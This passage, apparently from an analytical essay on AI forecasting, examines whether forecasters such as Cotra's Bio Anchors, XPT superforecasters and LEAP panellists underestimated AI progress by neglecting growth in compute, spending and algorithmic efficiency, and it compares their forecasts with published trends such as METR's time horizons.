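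Alexander gives a smaller gap. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Cotra's inputs multiply to only 2.4, and Davidson's original model used about 2.5. Alexander seems to have taken the 3.6 from the wrong column, since it is the growth in physical training compute according to Epoch AI's data (1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5). Over five years, an error by a factor of 4.5 a year compounds to about 1,900, whereas the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to about 240.

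Astral Codex Ten describes the distance that Bio Anchors had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. With constant growth, it is easy to calculate how long that takes:

| Rates corrected | Growth per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4× | 32 |
| Efficiency only | 5.5× | 16 |
| Everything except efficiency | 4.6× | 18 |
| All | 10.7× | 12 |

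Counting from 2020, Cotra's rates lead to 2052, close to her published median, and the corrected rates lead to 2032. This calculation is much simpler than her model, in which spending growth slows later in the century, but it shows why people can disagree about how many years a single error added to the forecast. Correcting efficiency moves the date 16 years earlier if it is done first, but only six years earlier if everything else has already been corrected.

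### How much of the gap was spending

The comparison probably makes Cotra's error on spending look larger than it was. Growth of 1.4 times a year, or a doubling every two years, is the rate she expected from 2025 to 2040. She expected much faster growth before then, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, and she expected a $1 billion run in 2025. Going from $20 million to $1 billion in five years requires growth of 2.2 times a year.

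Cotra didn't really leave out training length either, because she forecast the cost of the whole run, and using the same chips for longer costs more. Her 2.2 should therefore be compared with 1.7 × 1.5, or about 2.6, which is close to the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues measured for training costs. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. A forecast of chip purchases alone would have missed that third.

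If we use Cotra's near-term spending path instead of her later rate, her inputs together imply growth of 3.7 times a year. Efficiency still accounts for most of the gap, at 79%, while spending and training length together account for 14% and hardware prices for 7%.

Cotra also started from too low a level of hardware performance. In 2022 she raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, almost a tenfold increase. According to Hadshar, she did so because the original estimate used an outdated chip, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. None of these reasons concerns the long-run growth rate. At the growth rates in her original forecast, a tenfold error in the starting level shifts the forecast by about two and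 a half years.

### Why Cotra expected slow gains in efficiency

Cotra warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also used an older survey of six fields, in which the halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

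She then lengthened these halving times. Researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark such as image classification, she argued, but they could not measure progress on a transformative model because nobody had built one yet. Methods would have to carry over from other tasks. Training such a model with less compute might also require separate advances in, for example, vision and language. She settled on halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, which correspond to efficiency growing by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year, and said that some readers might reasonably shorten the times instead.

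Her adjustment caused only about 30% of her efficiency error, measured on a logarithmic scale. It lowered the growth rate from about 1.7 times a year, equivalent to a halving time of 16 months, to 1.3. The other 70% was already in the image-classification data, because 1.7 is still far below 3.0. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the choice of task, since later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard. By 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the obvious savings.

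The size of the error also depends on the 3.0 estimate, which is uncertain. In Crox's comparison, efficiency accounts for 39% of the total gap at the low end of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 6, and 69% at the high end. If one of the higher estimates that include post-training is right, efficiency's share is larger still.

Cotra didn't neglect growth by the definition used here, because she included it, looked up a measured rate and explained why she used a lower one. Her reasons sounded plausible at the time, and few measurements for language models existed that could have corrected them.

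### One wrong number or a wrong method

Alexander thinks the Bio Anchors method was sound but that one badly estimated parameter made its result wrong. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and effective compute has remained a useful measure of it. He argues that if Cotra had used the right rate of efficiency improvement, her report would have given roughly today's expectations six years early.

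Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had objected to the method itself. He didn't trust the comparisons with biology, and he expected a change in how people build AI that no rate of efficiency gains could capture. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster route before then. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that no such change has happened yet, but credits him with concluding that Cotra's date was too late. Reasoning models might count as the change Yudkowsky expected, since Bio Anchors leaves out the compute they use to answer, but Alexander considers the effect too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

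Crox's recalculation gives a reason to doubt that one parameter was enough. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander reports. Crox got to around 2030 by also cutting the compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He based this cut on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he acknowledged that such figures are hard to support with data. He attributed about half of the total change in the date to the growth rates.

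In 2020, a forecaster who knew every growth rate could still have put the date several years too late by overestimating the compute required.

Other critics focused on how Cotra handled uncertainty. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model that looks elaborate could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave the efficiency estimate as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that the model used single fixed values for core rates instead of distributions. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as what Alexander considers the current median. If Cotra had allowed for efficiency growth of anywhere from 1.2 to 3 times a year, her median might have changed little, but she would have given early dates a much higher probability.

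### Superforecasters and the price of a training run

The clearest evidence that earlier forecasters left things out comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on various risks to humanity. They discussed the questions in teams and wrote down their arguments. Three questions, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, covered quantities close to the inputs of Cotra's Bio Anchors model, so Hadshar could run the model with the superforecasters' numbers.

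The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive run had already cost more than $35 million in 2023, over a year before the superforecasters' deadline, but less than a tenth of Cotra's figure. The superforecasters were too low even though they made their forecast two years after Cotra published hers, and for an earlier date. By then, Cotra had become less confident in the billion-dollar run because technology companies' share prices had fallen sharply. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million. If that is right, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of 11, and Cotra was too high by a factor of 2.5.

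Their longer forecasts were further from the trend. Between their medians for 2024 and 2050, spending would double only every 8.4 years, growing 9% a year. That implies that the most expensive training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than the estimate for GPT-4.5. The table below converts their forecasts into yearly growth factors and compares them with the same data as before, counting training length as part of the cost.

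| Input | Superforecasters | Epoch AI's data | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | 1.09 | 2.6 | 51% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.18 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.54 | 3.0 | 39% |
| Effective compute (product) | 2.0 | 10.7 | 100% |

The superforecasters' totals were even lower than Cotra's, for a different reason. They expected efficiency to grow faster than she did but allowed almost no growth in spending. The comparison is rough because their rates for cost and hardware run to 2050, while the data end around 2025. A slowdown in the 2030s would bring their rates closer to the outcome. The efficiency question was also narrow, covering only image classification and the years to 2030.

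The teams' written arguments partly explain these figures. According to Hadshar, forecasters who predicted low spending usually estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One argument for low spending was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Forecasters who predicted higher spending looked at company budgets or earlier megaprojects and assumed that developers would scale up towards them. Some forecasters used hardware data so old that they unknowingly predicted future prices above those at the time of the forecast.

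Forecasters who applied a small multiplier to an old number came close to neglecting growth. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, and by 2022 newer work had put the doubling time at about six months. Anyone who searched for the growth rate could have found it. But many forecasters also gave reasons to expect a slowdown, such as that companies were cutting costs, that language models would run short of data, or that companies had increased spending partly for status. These reasons turned out to be wrong or premature, but forecasters who relied on them weren't neglecting growth.

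In the team discussions about efficiency, forecasters who extended the past rate ended up above the median, while those at or below the median assumed that progress would slow. They argued, for example, that researchers now cared more about building large models than cheap ones, and that very high growth rates tend to fall. These forecasters knew the trend but either hedged or misjudged whether it would continue.

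When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, its forecast date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090. The largest cause was the slow growth in spending they predicted. The model then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. They may have used a stricter definition, since the survey required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year. They also probably rejected parts of Cotra's model. In either case, most of their scepticism didn't come from their forecasts of compute.

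### Too high on compute, too low on benchmarks

In a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, forecasts were too low on AI benchmarks but too high on compute. If neglect of compute growth were the main reason for the low benchmark forecasts, the compute forecasts should have been too low as well. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's 111 questions on AI progress in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away and prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

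Prieto applied the probability integral transform to the distributions Metaculus gave when each question closed. Over all 69 questions, the results were consistent with no bias, but they differed by subject. Progress on benchmarks was faster than Metaculus forecast, while growth in compute and in the number of research papers was slower. Economic indicators were also slightly below the forecasts, but by too little to rule out chance.

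The compute questions, however, were about the combined speed of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and how much performance a dollar would buy in the best graphics chip, not about training compute. As Prieto points out, most TOP500 machines run scientific simulations, and some of the top ones contain no graphics chips at all. A forecaster could overestimate the speed of these machines and still have no idea how much Google or OpenAI would spend on a training run. The results are evidence against the view that forecasters are generally reluctant to predict growth in computing, but they don't test whether forecasters neglected growth in training compute, which matters most for language models.

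The tournament's timing also limits the evidence, because most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or shortly afterwards, largely missing the period when spending was most visible. Metaculus did only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over each question's range would have, and much worse than it did on its other questions. When forecasters were too high, they were usually far too high, with the outcome more often in the lowest tenth of the distribution than anywhere else below the median. An earlier Metaculus tournament, with 34 resolved questions on AI, showed no bias in either direction.

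Before 2023, forecasters underpredicted AI's scores on tests, but they did not consistently underpredict AI progress in general. Paying more attention to compute might have improved their forecasts of test scores.

### Surprises on tests of mathematics and knowledge

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13%, and the best result was 50%. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they expected 57%, and the best result was 67.5%. But on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, the best result was lower than they had forecast.

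More attention to training compute would have done little to prevent either miss. Google built Minerva, which set the record on MATH, from PaLM, which scored only 8.8% on the same test. Further training on mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%. Google then had the model attempt each problem many times and chose its most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from better data, further training and more compute when answering. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the record on MMLU with about the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had scored 60%, only three points above the forecast. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher and trained on more text.

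Earlier forecasters left out gains in efficiency and post-training, the inputs that were hardest to measure. A forecaster who had extrapolated training compute perfectly would still have been surprised. Adding a good estimate of efficiency would have brought the forecast closer, but the forecaster would still have had to convert that estimate into a test score.

XPT's participants made their forecasts in the months after Minerva's result. Their questions included the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages) and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

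| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depend on the same improvement in language models. If the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the chance of all four would be the lowest of the individual probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters look too pessimistic under either assumption, but the experts could have been unlucky.

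The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Since these forecasters were evidently willing to predict rapid technological growth, their low forecasts for AI need an explanation specific to AI, such as unfamiliarity with its spending trends or doubts about what language models could learn.

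### What simple extrapolation would have achieved

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants' accuracy on them with that of two formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either formula. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

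Both formulas did well overall, but that is weak evidence that participants should have extrapolated the AI trends. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and FRI attributes the formulas' success partly to this mix. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change is a very good forecast for such questions but a terrible one for MATH, which was among the few quantities changing quickly.

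Testing extrapolation on AI would require results for the AI questions alone, and the answer would still depend on what the formula extended. A straight line through recent MATH results soon passes 100%, the maximum score, while an S-shaped curve requires the forecaster to choose its steepness. The Olympiad question had no earlier series of medals to extend, and forecasters using the growth of compute would have needed a rule for how much compute a gold medal requires.

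Comparing the groups doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The experts did better on AI benchmarks. They may have known more about the input trends, but following AI closely could also have given them a better sense of what the newest models could do.

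### How much of the error was neglect

The effect of neglecting the growth trend can be roughly estimated for one forecast, the cost of the largest training run. Suppose the superforecasters had started from the $10 million that some teams believed was the current cost and applied growth of 2.4 times a year, the rate measured by Cottier and colleagues. They would have predicted about $72 million just over two years later, instead of $35 million. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 3.5 times a year, they would have predicted about $170 million. If the outcome was GPT-4.5's $400 million, these growth rates would have removed 29% and 64% of the error, respectively, on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from a starting point that was too low, and perhaps from GPT-4.5 being unusually expensive.

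This is close to an upper limit on neglect for that question, since some of the people who predicted slow growth had reasons for it. Neglect is also easiest to find on that question. Bio Anchors had hardly any, because Cotra included every input and explained her lowest rate. Nobody can calculate a share for the benchmark questions, but Minerva and Chinchilla suggest that overlooking growth in physical compute accounted for a minor part of the 2022 surprises. Forecasters may have neglected growth in efficiency more seriously, although they had few measurements of it in 2021.

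Earlier forecasts were too low partly because forecasters neglected some factors, mainly growth in spending. Forecasters can now avoid that mistake by looking up what training runs cost and how fast the cost is rising. Published growth rates help less with efficiency, which accounted for most of Cotra's error and for which estimates still differ by more than a factor of ten. Forecasters also still have to decide how much compute a task requires, which accounted for half of Crox's revision.

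## Who extrapolates now, and how fully

The argument's third premise is that forecasters now build growth into their forecasts. For that to happen, someone has to publish a growth rate, and forecasters have to know about it and use it. It is easy to confirm that the rates are public but much harder to confirm that forecasters use them. However, any forecast of a growing quantity implies a growth rate, which we can calculate and compare with the published one.

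The trends are easy to find on Epoch AI's dashboard and on METR's regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which offers the raw data and analysis code. Epoch AI republishes METR's results in *METR Time Horizons*. Sarma and colleagues count trend extrapolation among the field's main methods.

Anyone who looked up the time-horizon trend in early 2026 could have found two different rates. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but add that growth may have sped up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) puts the doubling time on software tasks since 2024 at about four months. It also finds doubling times of two to six months on several tests of science, mathematics and programming. Sarma and colleagues write that AI agents would be able to carry out week-long projects by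 the late 2020s at the older rate, and could do so by late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster one.

### Specialists start from the trend

Professional AI forecasters know these trends and use them. For example, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecast from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats METR's trend as the default. It describes 80% reliability on month-long tasks as unlikely by the start of 2028, and predicts that full automation of AI research before then would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the trend. That judgement is consistent with a four-month doubling time. The best 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take 6.8 doublings, or until the summer of 2028 at that rate.

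Specialists who extend the same chart can still disagree by years. METR (2026) notes that AGI would arguably have an infinite time horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project builds this into its model, and the dates it forecasts depend heavily on exactly how growth speeds up, but there is little data on that. METR also points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. Forecasters may therefore disagree about whether a system with a one-month horizon would replace a researcher or do much less.

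Specialists also sometimes guess too high. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, registered forecasts for the end of 2025. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

Superforecasters and AI experts outside this small group can also take expected progress into account. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), members of both groups estimated the probability that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast, and said how certain test results would change their estimates. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median probability would be 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. But both groups said they would learn little from AI beating humans on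 the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

Large technology companies also act as if growth will continue. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which Sarma and colleagues describe as an implicit forecast. They add that the forecast may be a poor one, because a company may spend heavily for fear of falling behind a competitor, even if it doubts that the technology will arrive soon.

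### What surveys of AI researchers suggest

AI researchers in general seem to rely much less on trends. Sarma and colleagues compare two surveys that asked when machines would outperform people at every task. In 2022 the median date was 2060, and a year later 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the surveys, so some change was reasonable. But a group that had already assumed fast growth would have expected much of this progress and had less reason to move its date by 13 years.

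The wording of the question had an even larger effect. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Some gap makes sense, because companies would need time to adopt machines that outperform people at every task, but a group that calculated its dates from the growth of computing power probably wouldn't give answers so far apart. The survey is now three years old, however, and researchers answered it before METR had published a time-horizon trend.

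### The growth rate that LEAP's panellists expected

The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys experts (such as computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters and members of the general public in monthly rounds called waves. Panellists give numerical answers and explain their reasons in writing.

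Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, tested almost directly whether panellists extrapolate. They forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened and median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

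Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is a factor of 2.27, or 1.18 doublings, and 8.4 months remained in the year, so the experts' median implies one doubling every 8.4/1.18 = 7.1 months. In the same wave, panellists also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, 2.4 doublings above the starting level. The table gives the implied doubling times for both questions, with a range for the second because panellists named only a year. The last two rows show what the published rates would give.

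| | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Date of an eight-hour horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 18–23 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 8–13 months |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 53–58 months |
| Older published rate | 3.4 hours | 7 months | September 2027 | 7 months |
| Faster published rate | 6.4 hours | 4 months | February 2027 | 4 months |

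Experts and superforecasters predicted nearly all the doublings that the older seven-month trend implies by the end of 2026, but only a little over half of those that the faster four-month trend implies. METR had published the faster rate nine months before the survey.

METR's published growth rates are mostly for the 50% horizon, and these calculations assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast. METR also takes time to test new models and skips some releases, so the record at the end of December may omit the newest models. The same was true in April, so if the delays are similar, they cancel out.

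The other answers make it doubtful that the panel looked up METR's older doubling time and applied it. Members of the public, few of whom are likely to follow METR's work, gave an answer close to the experts'. Anyone who knew the starting level and guessed that it would roughly double by the end of the year would also have given a similar answer. And if the experts had applied a seven-month doubling time to the eight-hour question, their median would have been 2027, not 2030. Together, their two medians imply that the doubling time will jump from about seven months in 2026 to between 29 and 39 months after that.

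The expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. That could explain some of the inconsistency, but probably not a fourfold or fivefold change in the doubling time. The superforecasters' two medians imply a much milder slowdown, with a doubling time of seven months in 2026 and 10 to 20 months afterwards.

On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by just another 10% in almost eight months. If the record doubled every seven months from its new level, it would reach 6.7 hours by the end of December.

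One model is weak evidence about a trend, because the record rises in steps whenever METR tests a better system, and a large step can precede a long pause. The survey closed three days after the Mythos result, so most panellists probably answered without knowing it. Wave 9 began on 19 May, but it was about catastrophic risks and AI-related harm, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), so it doesn't show how far they would have raised their forecasts if they had known.

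### When a low forecast is a hedge

The possibility of a slowdown has little effect on a median forecast over only eight months, though panellists may have forecast below the trend to allow for one, like the forecaster in the earlier example of 24-fold growth. Even if a forecaster thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of starting in any given year, there is a 78% chance that none will start by the end of December, so her median stays on the trend. If she accepts the four-month rate and still predicts 3.4 hours, she must think growth will more likely than not return to the older rate almost immediately.

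She might reasonably be unsure which rate is correct, in which case her forecast should fall between the 3.4 and 6.4 hours that the two rates give. If she weights them equally and averages the number of doublings, she gets 4.7 hours. A median of 3.4 gives the faster rate no weight, unless she also expects a slowdown or doubts that METR will test the best models in time.

Hedging better explains the forecasts on the eight-hour question, though the hedge would have to be large. The typical expert's median was 2030, so they gave less than a 50% chance to an eight-hour horizon by September 2027, the date that even the older rate implies. They therefore expected growth to fall, within 17 months, below a rate that had held for six years. An expert could defend this by pointing to a shortage of electricity or money, or to the difficulty of making AI reliable on long tasks, but without such a reason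 the forecast fits the definition of neglect.

Panellists' explanations of their answers to one Wave 5 question show how they hedge. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares how accurately AI systems and superforecasters predict real events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The models' best score was improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending this trend in a straight line, they projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

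LEAP's panellists expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters' score. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. One superforecaster it quotes expected the last bit of improvement to be the hardest, because AI systems would need to stay accurate across many unusual kinds of question and learn when not to be confident.

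Other panellists gave reasons to expect an early win. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where AI can look up far more information than a person. Developers also submit so many systems that one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. These panellists had thought carefully about how the score would change, so their forecasts don't count as neglect, even where they give a later date than the trend implies. However, Good Judgment quotes no panellist who mentions the projection for November 2026, and some may not have known about it.

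Progress has so far stayed close to the projection. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from Cassi AI at the top. This doesn't prove the panellists wrong, because they forecast when AI would beat superforecasters, not when it would match them. The human score also dates from 2024, and the institute had to adjust it statistically because today's AI systems answer different questions. But the straight-line projection, which used none of the panellists' arguments, has done at least as well as their median forecasts.

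### A benchmark with no growth rate to look up

Panellists can also guess far too low when nobody has published a trend for them to use. In Wave 4, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

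A reader's comment under the post gives a reason for caution. The test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score means it solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved. Chance can have a large effect on such a small test. A model that could solve 14% of problems of this kind would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one model does so rises as developers test more models.

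This case is also weak evidence on whether panellists neglected a known growth rate. When they answered, the best models had just gone from solving no hard problems to solving one, and nobody can estimate a reliable growth rate from that. A panellist could have started from growth in compute, or from METR's finding of rapid progress on other programming tests, but would then have had to convert it into a score. The forecast for 2030 is harder to excuse, because growth of four to five times a year would multiply training compute by more than a thousand between late 2025 and the end of 2030. An expert who expected models to solve only a few more problems out of 15 after that increase either gave compute little weight or thought it would help little with the hardest problems.

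The same panel stayed close to published figures when it forecast an input. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency had projected between 62 and 108. Panellists could look up an existing forecast of this quantity, so they didn't have to choose a growth rate or work out how computing power affects a test score.

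### How the groups differ

Superforecasters have changed the most since the 2022 tournament, when they gave much lower probabilities than domain experts did to the progress AI actually made on mathematics and knowledge tests. As late as Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute found that when the two groups disagreed, experts tended to predict more progress. But superforecasters have since given earlier median dates than experts for an eight-hour time horizon, AI beating superforecasters at forecasting, and AGI.

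Their view of AI's overall importance has also moved further. In Wave 8, panellists repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale for comparing technologies, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their answers by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. An upward shift over nine months could be a sound response to unexpectedly fast progress.

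The AGI dates are forecasts of when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming that they do so before 2100. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for a similar earlier question, the organisers treated predictions of what other panellists would say as direct forecasts of AI progress. It adds that many respondents had probably misread the question. The organisers corrected the wording of their report but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. Time-horizon questions avoid this problem because METR's measurements determine the answer.

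The public differs from the other two groups mainly on longer forecasts. Its median for the end of 2026 was only slightly lower than the experts', but its date for an eight-hour horizon was seven years later. We would expect this if many people know roughly where AI stands today but don't apply a growth rate to it. Exponential growth bias or a general belief that AI progress will soon slow could produce the same pattern.

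Forecasts often differ more within each group than between groups. Sarma and colleagues report that in an earlier LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. Some members of every group may therefore be extrapolating the trend in full even though the group's median forecast is well below it.

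## The record of forecasters who extrapolated

If forecasters used to guess too low because they left out growth, those who extrapolate a trend should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. The best evidence on this comes from a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, respondents forecast the state of AI on 31 December 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). They could skip any question. AI Digest gave them the best AI score so far on each benchmark, so nobody had to look up the starting point.

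In all, 421 people answered. AI Digest had reached most of them through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

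The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The last column is the actual gain divided by the forecast gain, so a number above 1 means that AI improved more than they expected.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
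| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

Four of the five outcomes were above the forecast median, two of them only slightly. If the forecasts had no bias and the questions were independent, four or more would be above it 19% of the time. But one strong model can set several records at once, and if the errors have an average correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The results show no clear bias, but with so little data, only a very large bias would be visible.

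Respondents could also give a range with an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and a little over a third did. Across the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, with an average of 81%. The ranges were therefore about the right width, though the people who gave them were probably more careful than the other respondents.

The largest errors were on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory, and they included both underestimates and overestimates. AI companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

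Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, that would happen 12% of the time. The weapons question is hard to score because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. AI Digest first expected to leave it unresolved and later counted it as a yes.

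### Did the extrapolators do better?

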